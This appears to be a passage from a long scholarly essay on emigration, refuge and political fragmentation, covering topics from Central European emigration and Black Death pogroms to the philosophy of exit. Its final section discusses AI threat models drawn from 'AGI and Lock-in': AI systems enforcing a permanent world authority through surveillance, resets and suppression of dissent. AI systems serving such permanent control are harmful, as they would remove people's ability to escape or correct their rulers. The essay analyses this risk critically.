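Some simple arithmetic suggests caution about how much emigration can explain. The emigrants were about 8% of all citizens of these countries. If they had stayed and kept their views, the average score on the liberalism scale would have been higher by

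0.08 × 0.52 ≈ 0.04

standard deviations, which is very little. Half a million votes is also only about 1% of the votes cast in a region of about 100 million people. That could decide a close election, but it could not turn a whole region away from liberal democracy. If emigration did much of the damage, it was probably because the people who left would have organised protests, run newspapers or argued with their relatives. A change in the countries' relationship with Brussels also came at the same time as the emigration. The European Union could press governments hard while they were waiting to join, and much less once they were members.

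Poland shows that the decline could be reversed even after large losses. In October 2023 voters there removed the party that had spent eight years weakening the courts' independence. Turnout was about 74%, and more than half a million Poles voted from abroad.

In *Inward and Outward Migration under Shifting Legal-Democratic Regimes* (2025), the economist Assaf Razin describes a different order of events, in which large and sudden immigration can weaken democratic institutions and emigration usually follows the decline. The country then loses skilled people it would need for its recovery. European Union membership affects how strongly people respond. Razin's working paper has not been peer reviewed and relies on data from rich and middle-income countries.

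The timing supports Auer and Schaub's account of how the process began in Central and Eastern Europe. Large-scale movement west started in 2004, six years before Viktor Orbán began to remake Hungary's institutions and eleven before Poland's government moved against the courts, so the first emigrants cannot have been fleeing those changes. Later ones may have been. Auer and Schaub accept that the process can reinforce itself, as liberal people first leave for work and others like them later leave because of the politics.

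### Money and ideas sent home

Migrants sent home about $716 billion in 2019. In a country where the ruling party trades jobs and food for votes, a family supported by a daughter working abroad is freer to vote against it. Emigrants also send home opinions. Most of the research that Auer and Schaub review, much of it on poorer countries, finds that the money and the opinions help democracy, for example by raising turnout and lowering support for corruption.

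Mexico provides evidence on both sides. Tobias Pfutze found that as one-party rule ended there, opposition parties were more likely to win power in municipalities with more migration. But Goodman and Hiskey, whom Auer and Schaub cite, found that people in high-emigration municipalities participated less in politics, perhaps because their attention had moved to the country where their relatives lived. Both findings can be true, since an opposition can win on a low turnout if the ruling party can no longer buy votes.

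Where emigrants go also matters. Many Moldovans left after the late 1990s, some for Western Europe and some for Russia. Barsbai, Rapoport, Steinmayr and Trebesch (2017) found that communities whose emigrants went west turned against the governing Communists, while those whose emigrants went to Russia did not.

Auer and Schaub doubt that all such findings reflect what emigrants learn abroad. People who already favour democracy may choose to live in democratic countries, and they would have influenced their relatives even without leaving. In that case, a village with many emigrants in the West becomes more liberal because of the kind of people it produces. This objection applies to simple comparisons between places. The Moldovan study is less open to it than most because it compares communities before and after emigration began.

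The evidence closest to moral reform comes from Mali, where most girls undergo genital cutting. Idrissa Diabate and Sandrine Mesplé-Somps found in 2019 that families were less likely to have their daughters cut in places with more returned migrants. Most of the effect came from migrants returning from Côte d'Ivoire, where the practice is less common. They had not left Mali as dissenters, and many had probably never questioned the practice until they lived abroad. When they returned, they could tell their neighbours that uncut girls grew up and married like anyone else.

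### Why the results differ

The studies look at different kinds of departure. A simple formula shows how the same number of emigrants can strengthen protest in one place and weaken it in another. Let *e* be the share of a country's critics who leave. Let *w* be how active the leavers were compared with the average critic, and let *b* measure how much more seriously the government takes the remaining critics because others have gone. If pressure for reform starts at 1, it becomes

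(1 − *we*)(1 + *be*)

The first bracket is the loss of voice and the second is the effect of the threat. The table uses invented values.

| Share of critics who leave | Leavers are typical, government minds (*w* = 1, *b* = 4) | Leavers are twice as active, government minds (*w* = 2, *b* = 4) | Leavers are twice as active, government hardly minds (*w* = 2, *b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
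| 10% | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 1.54 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The first departures add to the pressure for reform only if *b* is larger than *w*. Even then, the pressure falls once too many people have left, as Pfaff and Kim found in the East German counties.

Sweden resembles the first column. Who left depended more on frost and cheap transport than on politics, so the labour movement did not lose an unusual number of its future leaders. Employers also needed the workers who remained. Central and Eastern Europe resembles the last column, because emigrants were unusually liberal and a government that disliked liberals had little reason to want them back. In the 1970s, East Germany's rulers chose who left, and they picked troublemakers.

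The formula leaves out emigrants' contact with home. A country loses less when an active critic leaves if she keeps writing, sends money and votes from abroad. Letters from America kept Swedish emigration going for decades, and cheap telephone calls now make contact much easier. However, an emigrant who phones her mother every week cannot join a demonstration in her home town, and few emigrants from Central and Eastern Europe vote in elections at home.

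The value of *b* also depends on whether the people who remain could really leave. A Swedish labourer could buy a ticket to America without permission. For most of East Germany's history, its citizens could leave only if the government let them, so their threats to go put little pressure on it. In the autumn of 1989 they could get out through Hungary or Czechoslovakia, and for a few weeks the government had to assume that anyone might follow. On 9 November it announced freer travel, hoping to calm people, but crowds went to the Wall that night and made the guards open it.

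## When fragmentation aids persecution and exit serves bad causes

As plague spread from Italy and France in 1348, people began to claim that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Interrogators in Switzerland tortured Jews until they confessed, and the rumour spread into the Holy Roman Empire. Pope Clement VI condemned it in two formal letters, but over the next two years townspeople and officials attacked most of the Empire's Jewish communities and wiped out many of them. If the refuge argument is right, threatened families should have found safety nearby under another of the Empire's hundreds of rulers, but few did.

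### Rival lords and the Black Death pogroms

Church law forbade Christians to lend money at interest, so Jewish lenders had few competitors, and rulers taxed their profits heavily. In 1211 King John of England demanded £44,000 from the country's Jews. His total yearly revenue during his reign ranged from about £22,000 to £99,000. In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, Finley and Koyama (2018) argue that competition between rulers for this income left Jews more exposed to persecution during crises.

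Finley and Koyama (2016), in the working paper version of *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, graded what happened to 340 Jewish communities on a scale from 1 (spared) to 5 (destroyed). Expulsion scored 2, a few deaths 3 and many deaths 4. Only 37 communities escaped harm. Scores were 0.79 higher in free cities, 1.06 higher in bishops' seats and 1.16 higher in archbishops' seats than in towns under the emperor or a secular prince. These figures allow for trade, region, earlier pogroms and the spread of the plague, which had no meaningful link with the violence.

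Their model explains why rivalry might matter. Suppose *n* rulers tax the same lenders. Each sets his own rate without caring how much the others lose, so together they tax too heavily and the lending shrinks. Each ruler ends up with

α² / (*n* + 1)²

where α stands for how profitable the lending is. The table uses an invented value of 12 for α.

| Rulers taxing the same lenders | Amount lent | Revenue of each ruler | Revenue of all rulers |
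|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Now suppose it costs 20 to keep a mob out of the Jewish quarter. A sole ruler will pay, because he would otherwise lose 36. Two rival rulers would lose 16 each, or 32 in total, so neither will pay the 20 alone. They will protect the quarter only if they agree to share the cost.

The emperor, Charles IV, protected the Jews of Prague, his capital. In Nuremberg, where he had less power, he gave the city council a letter excusing it in advance for any harm to the city's Jews. Late in 1349 a crowd drove them into a square and killed them. Charles also granted Archbishop Baldwin of Trier the property and debts of Jews there if they were massacred, and a massacre followed.

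This evidence has limits. The full set of measures accounts for only about 15% of the variation between communities. Jews in Habsburg lands also fared worse than most, although Duke Albert II of Austria was known for trying to protect them. Finley and Koyama suggest that this was because Albert's family was competing with the emperor's, but this is a guess they made after seeing the result.

The comparison group includes towns under secular princes, the strongest of whom, by the 1340s, ruled their lands independently and had claimed the right to tax the Jews there. Jews in such towns generally suffered less than those in free cities. The greatest danger therefore seems to have come from several rulers claiming the same people in the same town, a problem that separate states, each with one undisputed ruler, need not have.

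### Witch trials and rival churches

Many medieval Europeans believed in witches, but church authorities rarely prosecuted anyone for witchcraft before 1400. Most of the trials came between about 1520 and 1700. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, blame competition between churches. They argue that where Catholics and Protestants lived close together and neither could outlaw the other, clergy could win followers by holding public trials, which showed that they protected people from the devil. The accused usually belonged to the same church as their prosecutors.

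Leeson and Russ collected records of at least 10,805 witch trials in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. Courts tried 43,240 people, of whom 16,333 died. To measure religious competition, they counted 424 battles in the religious wars of 1522 to 1654. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people on trial, or about 3% when they compared each country only with itself at other times. Future battles did not predict current trials, which makes coincidence less likely. Moss and Kroeker (2025), in *Witch Trials and Confessional Conflicts (1300-1850)*, mapped the overlap between trials and conflicts, but they used the same data, so their map is not independent support.

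The country totals match the theory less neatly.

| Modern country | People tried for witchcraft | Tried per million inhabitants | Religious battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16,474 | 1,373 | 104 |
| Switzerland | 9,796 | 9,796 | 4 |
| Scotland | 3,563 | 5,090 | 32 |
| England | 1,197 | 326 | 65 |
| Netherlands | 369 | 246 | 54 |
| Italy | 604 | 50 | 15 |

Switzerland had by far the most trials for its size and hardly any battles, while the Netherlands had many battles and few trials. Battles may be a poor measure of religious competition in Switzerland, where neighboring Catholic and Protestant cantons mostly did not fight. Still, something besides religious competition must explain much of the difference.

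Independent local courts may be one reason fragmentation can aid persecution. Finley and Koyama cite research by Koyama and Noel Johnson on seventeenth-century France, where regions with more fragmented law held more witch trials until the crown took control of the courts and restricted torture. Leeson and Russ tested whether the strength of governments, measured by tax revenue per head, affected witch trials and found that it had little effect. But they had tax figures for only 58 of their 233 combinations of country and decade, so their test does not rule out a larger one.

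Yardstick competition between neighbouring territories also encouraged persecution. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Bamberg and Würzburg were "beginning to uproot this weed".

Borders could also protect a witch-hunter. In 1485 the bishop of Brixen stopped the trials that the friar Heinrich Kramer was running in Innsbruck and told him to leave. Kramer went back to Germany and wrote *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for judges. The bishop had no power outside his diocese, so he could not stop printers in Speyer from publishing it, and it went through nearly thirty editions by 1620.

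Religious dissenters were no safer under a single church. The Spanish Inquisition allowed barely two dozen executions for witchcraft, but it hunted Protestants and any Jewish converts it suspected of keeping their old faith. Spain was safer than Würzburg for an old woman with a bad reputation, but not for a Lutheran. Leeson and Russ argue that the Catholic Church did not need witch trials in Spain because it could destroy its rivals there.

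Witch trials also fell sharply after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed each territory's church, even though the Holy Roman Empire still had hundreds of rulers. If Leeson and Russ are right, the killing fell because the religious contest was settled, and reducing it did not require uniting the territories.

### Expulsion and the next town

Rulers could also banish Jews instead of killing them. Doten-Snitker (2020), in *Contexts of State Violence*, studied cities in the western Holy Roman Empire between 1000 and 1520 and found that most never expelled their Jews, and that those that did were trying to settle challenges to their sovereignty. For example, a council could show that it, not the emperor, governed the town by expelling Jews whom the emperor claimed as his own.

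Expelled families often moved only a few miles. When Cologne expelled its Jews in 1424, some settled in Deutz, across the Rhine. Nuremberg expelled its Jews in 1499, and from 1528 a large community grew in Fürth, about five miles away, under other lords. Jews from Augsburg moved to nearby villages and continued trading with the city. Local lords gained taxpayers, and the families kept some of their old customers.

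This only partly made up for the expulsion. People lost their houses and often the money owed to them. The new lord usually sold them protection for a limited number of years, after which he could raise the price or send them away. Families expelled from Nuremberg also had to live elsewhere for almost thirty years before Fürth opened to them.

Neighbouring towns and a higher authority both helped the Jews of Frankfurt. The city had confined them to one narrow street since 1462, but their community grew from 260 people in 1543 to 2,700 in 1613, according to *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*. In 1614 a crowd led by the baker Vincenz Fettmilch plundered the street and drove them out. They took shelter in Hanau and other nearby towns. In 1616 the emperor had Fettmilch beheaded, and soldiers escorted the Jews home.

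People expelled from one territory could not find refuge nearby if the neighbouring authorities had already agreed to persecute them. Early in 1349 the bishop of Strasbourg, Alsatian lords and delegates from several cities met at Benfeld to decide what to do about the Jews. Strasbourg's delegates defended them, but within weeks a revolt replaced the city council, and the new council had hundreds of Jews burned.

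After Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, tens of thousands crossed into Portugal. King João II charged them for entry, let most of them stay only eight months, and enslaved some who could not leave in time. His successor Manuel wanted to marry a daughter of the Spanish monarchs, who insisted that he expel the Jews. In 1497 he forced most of them to accept baptism instead. Navarre, under Spanish pressure, expelled its Jews a year later. The Ottoman sultan, who had no reason to please Spain, admitted many exiles.

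People expelled from large kingdoms had to go further and were kept out for longer. Edward I of England, who had already taxed the country's Jews into poverty, expelled them all in 1290, and Parliament granted him a large tax in return. Jews could not live openly in England again until the 1650s. So a sole ruler might protect a minority only while it was worth more to him than its enemies would pay to have it expelled. Nuremberg's Jews lost their homes too, but the next lord's land was an hour or two's walk away.

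### Refugees who persecuted

Exit can also give persecuted people the power to persecute. Geneva in the 1550s was full of French Protestants who had fled the Catholic authorities, including its leading pastor, John Calvin. The Spanish physician Miguel Servetus, who denied the Trinity, was living in France under a false name. In 1553 a French refugee in Geneva denounced him in a letter to a Catholic cousin, and Calvin supplied letters in Servetus's handwriting as evidence. The Catholic authorities then imprisoned Servetus, who escaped and went to Geneva.

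Before sentencing Michael Servetus, Geneva asked the churches of Zurich, Bern, Basel and Schaffhausen for advice, and all four condemned him. Calvin wanted him beheaded, which was quicker, but the council had him burned. The Swiss cities governed themselves, but this did not protect Servetus because their churches agreed.

But Geneva's power stopped at its borders. Sebastian Castellio, a teacher who had quarrelled with Calvin and moved to Basel, helped publish a book there in 1554 against killing heretics. He later wrote that killing a man does not defend a doctrine. Calvin's allies attacked him for years, but he kept his post at the university and died a free man.

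The Puritans of Massachusetts left England because they disliked its official church. In Boston they were a majority with their own courts, and in 1658 they made it a capital crime for banished Quakers to return. They hanged Quakers under this law between 1659 and 1661. A group may hate being persecuted without objecting to persecution in general, and people who cross an ocean for their faith are often stricter about it than those who stay behind.

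Rhode Island, founded by religious exiles from Massachusetts, refused its neighbours' demand to drive Quakers out. Mary Dyer lived there and could have stayed, but she went back to Boston to challenge its law against Quakers, and in 1660 the magistrates hanged her. Rhode Island could shelter Quakers but could not stop Massachusetts from hanging them, and the executions ended only after Charles II ordered the colony to stop in 1661.

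### Slaveholders who left

Some people leave to keep doing what a reform forbids. Britain ended slavery in the Cape Colony in 1834, though owners could keep freed people as unpaid apprentices until 1838. Over the next decade perhaps 15,000 Boers, descendants of Dutch, German and French settlers, moved inland beyond British control. Their grievances included frontier wars and a shortage of land, and many had owned few slaves or none. Piet Retief, one of their leaders, promised in 1837 that nobody would live in slavery, but he also wanted to preserve "proper relations between master and servant".

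Piet Retief's niece Anna Steenkamp wrote that the freeing of slaves offended her less than their "being placed on an equal footing with Christians". In the Transvaal, one of the republics the Boers founded, settlers captured African children and held them as "apprentices" into adulthood. Its constitution of 1858 ruled out equality between white and black people in church or state. Meanwhile, the Cape introduced a vote in 1853 that depended on property, not colour. The Boers' departure may have made that easier, but it harmed African people further north.

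Leaving Mexico helped settlers in Texas keep their slaves. Most settlers had gone there in the 1820s for cheap land, and many brought slaves. When Mexico abolished slavery in 1829, the settlers won an exemption for Texas. When it restricted the import of slaves a year later, they called their slaves servants on 99-year contracts. Slavery was one of several quarrels behind their revolt in 1835, and the new republic's 1836 constitution barred its congress from freeing slaves. Texas had about 5,000 slaves that year and more than 180,000 in 1860. The border also helped some slaves, who became free by escaping south to Mexico.

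After the Confederacy lost the American Civil War, several thousand southerners emigrated to Brazil, where slavery was still legal. The emperor, Pedro II, encouraged them with cheap land. Some bought slaves, but many were too poor. A large number soon went home. They were too few to affect how long Brazil kept slavery.

Having many independent governments makes it more likely that a heretic will find a tolerant one, but also that slaveholders will find one that permits slavery. Suppose ten governments decide independently and each has a 90% chance of banning slavery. The chance that all ten ban it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that slaveholders have at least one haven. Ending slavery everywhere requires every government to act, so moral reform sometimes needs the same coordination among rulers that closes refuges for dissenters, as with the British warships off Brazil.

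A fugitive mainly needs a haven's authorities to leave her alone, while a slaveholder needs courts that recognise slaves as his property and patrols that catch runaways. Texans had to fight a war to get a government that would provide both. Fragmentation therefore probably helps a single runaway more than a single slaveholder, but a successful haven for slavery can harm hundreds of thousands of people.

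### Nozick and Kukathas on the right to leave

Some philosophers think the freedom to leave can secure most of what justice requires. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for one community to be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people may found communities of any kind and recruit willing members, but may not force a way of life on others. Individual communities could be communist or strictly religious, though the framework as a whole could not.

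He imagined that you could create any world you liked and fill it with people, but that they could leave for worlds of their own. Only a world that nobody wanted to leave would last, he reasoned. If your community gave a member much less than she was worth to others, another community would offer her more, so competition would protect her from exploitation.

Nozick conceded that in real life communities can harm their neighbours, moving is expensive, and a community may keep its members from learning about alternatives. He therefore wanted a central authority to settle disputes and enforce the right to leave. He also thought children must somehow be "informed of the range of alternatives in the world", though he did not explain how to do this against their parents' wishes. But he accepted that a free system would let an adult sell himself into slavery and so lose the freedom to leave.

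In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas pictures a good society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He argues that people should be free to form groups and to leave them, and that the state should not try to make each group internally just. He would leave alone even a group that keeps its girls out of school. People disagree about justice, he argues, and a state strong enough to correct every group can impose its own errors on all of them. Australian officials, for example, took many Aboriginal children from their families during the twentieth century and described it as protection.

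Kukathas admits that some groups will treat their members, including children, badly. He also accepts that freedom to leave means little without a wider society open to those who leave. This condition resembles the second link in the refuge argument, that dissenters must be admitted elsewhere.

### Okin and Barry's reply

Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early that they should obey. A woman who leaves may lose her children and everyone she knows. In an earlier book, Okin had used Hirschman's ideas of exit and voice to argue that a wife who would be poor after a divorce has less influence over her husband.

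The leaving formula from the first section makes her point clearer. In an invented example, a man with a trade has a 0.9 chance of getting away for good. Life outside is worth 100 to him, being caught is worth −50, and he loses 10 by leaving, so leaving is worth 90 − 5 − 10 = 75. His wife has the same chance of escape, but without schooling she can expect a life worth only 50, and she loses 40 by leaving because she would lose her children. Leaving is therefore worth 45 − 5 − 40 = 0 to her. To keep them both, the community must give him a life worth at least 75, but it can treat her far worse before she leaves.

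Kukathas could reply that people are not unfree just because they would lose a great deal by leaving a community, and that everyone who leaves loses something. Brian Barry addressed this in *Culture and Equality* (2001) by distinguishing kinds of loss. A believer who leaves a church loses its rites, and former friends may refuse to see him. The state cannot fairly prevent either loss, but it can act when a group deprives those who leave of their livelihood.

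Barry's example was the Hutterites, a Christian group whose members own everything in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for joining another church had no right to any of its property, although they had worked there for years. Barry thought people in that position should receive something to start a new life with, because otherwise the threat of poverty could keep members from leaving.

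The hardship of leaving a religious community can vary widely, even between people whose legal freedom to leave is much the same. Spinoza and Uriel da Costa were both educated Jews in seventeenth-century Amsterdam, one of Europe's most tolerant cities, and both came from families of Portuguese converts who had found safety in the Dutch Republic. Their congregation expelled Spinoza in 1656, and he went on to earn a living grinding lenses and to write the books that made him famous. It had earlier banned da Costa for denying that the soul is immortal, and he could not bear the isolation. In 1640 he submitted to a public whipping so that he could return, and soon afterwards he shot himself.

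Okin and Barry both concede that the right to leave protects people, though Okin objects that many women have it only on paper. Barry would let adults join groups with rules he disliked, such as churches that refuse to ordain women, provided they could leave without ruinous losses. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much a state should do to make leaving possible. Schooling every girl and banning forced marriage would make leaving a more realistic option, but officials would have to enter communities that Kukathas would leave alone. His worry about powerful officials applies even when their purpose is good.

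### Children, animals and future people

Some people cannot leave their government or community at all, and a small child can leave only if an adult takes her. Britain admitted nearly 10,000 mostly Jewish children from Nazi-controlled territory in 1938 and 1939, after parents sent them and volunteers organised the journeys. But a child in danger from her own parents has nobody to send her. Barry and Okin therefore put great weight on education. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about 14, and Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children too.

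Competition between governments can make things worse for farm animals. When Britain banned narrow stalls for pregnant pigs in 1999, its farmers had to compete with pork from countries that still used them. The British herd shrank considerably over the following decade, although disease and a strong pound also contributed. The European Union restricted the stalls across all its members from 2013. Because pigs cannot leave a country that allows the stalls, freedom to move across borders helps the businesses that want to keep using them. Animals gain from fragmentation only when people in one country set an example that others follow.

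People not yet born cannot threaten to leave, and no neighbouring state can take them in. Governments that compete for today's residents may even attract them with policies that leave debts or polluted land to later generations. Still, future people may benefit from fragmentation, because a bad decision by one of many governments does not bind everyone who comes later.

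## Whether a single AI-backed world authority would end exit

If one government ruled the whole world, its mistakes would bind everyone, including people not yet born, and nobody could escape them by crossing a border. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name singleton to a world order with one highest decision-making authority that can put down any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

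Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become so stable that later generations cannot change them. A single world authority would not necessarily cause it, since an elected world parliament could change its policies every few years. Lock-in could also happen without a world authority, if several states each fixed their own values for good. The worst case for dissenters is a world authority that is also locked in, because they could neither leave it nor change it.

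### How AI could preserve values for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would make that worst case technically possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that such an order could be built and maintained, and say little about how likely anyone is to build it.

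The founders would first have to preserve their values without corruption. Writing does this poorly because it can't answer new questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, for example. Founders with advanced AI could store a mind trained on their views, or perhaps a digital copy of a human brain, and consult it whenever a new question came up. They could keep several copies to protect it from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies the figure is about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on several continents would also prevent a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

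Next, the founders would need subordinates who carried out those values faithfully. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and clerks with wishes of their own, but AI systems could do the work of both. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve this problem with enough time and effort, though they do not predict that anyone will.

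Even a loyal system might change as it learned about the world. The institution could guard against this by starting a fresh copy of the original mind for every important decision, resetting working systems often, and having several systems vote. But voting corrects only random errors, so it would not help if one bad argument persuaded every copy. Finnveden and colleagues write that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such an argument, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. They are less certain about this part of their case than about the rest. It would also affect moral dissenters most, because such an institution would have the most reason to suppress new moral arguments.

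Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and argue that it could then afford to watch everybody. In 2022, renting eight computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person continuously for a year would cost $87,600. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, seven times the world's yearly output.

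But they also cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the faster rate, the cost would fall to about $2.3 trillion in ten years, less than the world's military spending in 2024. At the slower rate, it would still be about $19 trillion after twenty years. AI might also make the world much richer, and an institution would hardly need to watch everyone all the time.

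A single AI-backed world authority might have to control three things: weapons, ways of escaping its reach, and possibly some ideas. People who escaped could build a rival. No place on Earth would be out of its reach, so preventing escape would mean banning unauthorised space travel. Controlling ideas might matter less to it than to a human dictator, whose generals can be persuaded to turn against him. Dissenters might therefore be free to say almost anything but have no hope of changing the government.

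Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a single AI-backed world authority could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all progress.

### What outsiders contributed to past upheavals

No government has lasted nearly that long. Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons, and outsiders had some part in each.

| Source of instability | Example | What outsiders contributed |
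|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years | Foreign armies defeated it |
| Ageing and death of leaders | Soviet policy softened after Stalin died, and Chinese policy after Mao died | The new leaders could compare their countries with richer ones |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Printers in one territory supplied readers in others |
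| Revolt from within | East Germans marched in 1989 | Hungary opened its border, and West German television showed people leaving |

A world government would automatically remove only the threat of foreign intervention. Its leaders would still grow old, people would still invent things, and subjects could still rebel. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could deal with these threats too, since machines do not age and an army of loyal machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Ageing may not matter much anyway, as they mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without it the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

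The economist Bryan Caplan puts far more weight on succession. In his 2008 chapter on the totalitarian threat, extracted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he argues that a totalitarian state survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, the state must let its rising officials learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn abroad demoralises them. Mikhail Gorbachev is a good example. He visited France and Italy as a provincial official in the 1970s, and recalled in his memoirs that he came home wondering why Soviet citizens lived so much worse.

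A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because its future leaders would have nowhere better to visit. Caplan therefore calls movement towards world government the great political danger. In a post at Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last a thousand more, though he admitted that this was guesswork. Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point per century.

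In these extracts, Caplan discusses foreign examples, not refuges. The LessWrong post *Singleton* does address refuge, asking whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen without the mass departure of their people. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin makes the loss of refuge his main objection to a world state. He favours free trade and nearly open borders, and he opposes a world state for the same reason, since people harmed by it could not leave.

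He also warns that a democratic world government might not stay democratic. He writes that if it had a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, the chance over a century would be 37%. In fact, 37% is roughly the chance that it would stay democratic for the whole century (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the chance of dictatorship is about 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, however, and a dictatorship need not be totalitarian. Somin puts the chance of global totalitarianism in the first century or two of a world government at "far less than 50 percent".

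The historical record is only slightly reassuring. Most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, but all of them had rivals, which a single world authority would not. *Singleton* suggests studying isolated societies instead, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. They banned Christianity nationwide in 1614, and in the 1630s they enforced the ban more harshly and made it a capital crime for Japanese people to go abroad and return. The shogunate lasted more than two centuries after that and fell fifteen years after American warships arrived in 1853.

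Thousands of Christians near Nagasaki kept their faith in secret, without priests or any hope of leaving, until they revealed themselves to a French missionary in 1865. The new Meiji government sent more than 3,000 of them into internal exile and lifted the ban on Christianity only in 1873, partly because Western governments objected. So a belief can survive a long time without exit if the authorities, like the Tokugawa, cannot see into every house. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have that ability.

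### Kant on universal monarchy

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a "universal monarchy" in which one power had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such an empire would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed instead a league of free states in which strangers would have a limited right of hospitality. A country could turn a stranger away only if doing so would not lead to his destruction.

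Kant's prediction that a universal monarchy would collapse assumes that officials cannot govern distant places well. That was reasonable when orders travelled by horse, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that one government already administers China, with almost a fifth of the world's people, and they see no basic barrier to governing more. AI officials would make governing at that scale easier. If Kant was right that a universal monarchy would be despotic but wrong that it would collapse, the despotism would be permanent, which is worse than he feared.

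### Dangerous technology and the case for global enforcement

Bostrom also makes the best argument on the other side. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he suggests that some level of technology may almost guarantee the devastation of civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself. He thinks the present order is dangerous because the police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, governments cannot reliably cooperate even on the gravest problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will probably want to do harm.

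Bostrom illustrates the danger with an invented history, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Deterrence between governments would not help, since any angry person could destroy a city.

In a world like that, borders would protect reckless laboratories as well as heretics, since either needs only one permissive government. A country that shelters a heretic does his enemies very little harm, but a country that lets a company build an uncontrollable AI system, or a virus designed to spread, endangers the rest of the world.

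Bostrom's support for surveillance is conditional, though people often read him as calling for a surveillance state. According to a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the chance that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The commenter adds that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in an extreme case, such as a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions.

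The decision then depends on two risks, as *Singleton* notes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world authority would cut the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century from 10% to 4% but bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should accept it, because it removes 6 points of risk and adds 5. If it cut the chance of catastrophe only to 6%, the same person should refuse. Nobody can estimate either risk to within a point or two, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. Caplan thinks that people who seek safety in world government could easily bring on the greater danger.

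### Movement inside a union

A larger authority can also make it easier to leave a smaller one. Citizens of any European Union country can move to another for three months with only an identity document, and can stay longer if they work, study or support themselves. EU law therefore obliges Germany to admit a Hungarian who dislikes his own government. In the United States, by contrast, an 1850 federal law obliged free states to return people who had fled slavery.

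The difference is what the union requires of its members, and one union can require them both to admit people and to return them. Since 2004 EU countries have handed over suspects to one another under the European Arrest Warrant. For 32 kinds of serious offence, the court receiving a warrant does not check whether the act would be a crime in its own country. EU members also agreed in 1997 to regard one another as safe, so they rarely consider asylum claims from each other's citizens.

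Courts can still refuse some extraditions. Carles Puigdemont, who led Catalonia's attempt to secede from Spain in 2017, fled to Belgium, and German police arrested him the following March. A German court refused to extradite him for rebellion because his conduct was not an equivalent crime in Germany, but it was willing to extradite him for misusing public money. Spain then withdrew the warrant. Politicians have used similar discretion for less admirable purposes. In December 2024 Hungary gave asylum to Marcin Romanowski, a former Polish deputy minister whom Polish prosecutors accused of misusing a fund for crime victims.

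Somin concedes that a world government might make people freer to move by removing the barriers nation-states now put up. This could be a large gain for most people alive today, since poor people from poor countries can rarely get visas to rich ones. But he notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. China's household registration system, for example, has long made it hard for rural migrants to use schools and hospitals in the cities where they work.

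Free movement inside a union protects people against its member states but not against the union itself. A European whom the EU treated badly could still move to Canada, and a whole country can leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020. People under a world union would have no outside country to move to. The union could in theory let a province secede, but a province free to arm itself would be a potential rival, and by definition a singleton has none. At most, it could let people choose between provinces that differ on matters it left to them.

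### Keeping different laws under one authority

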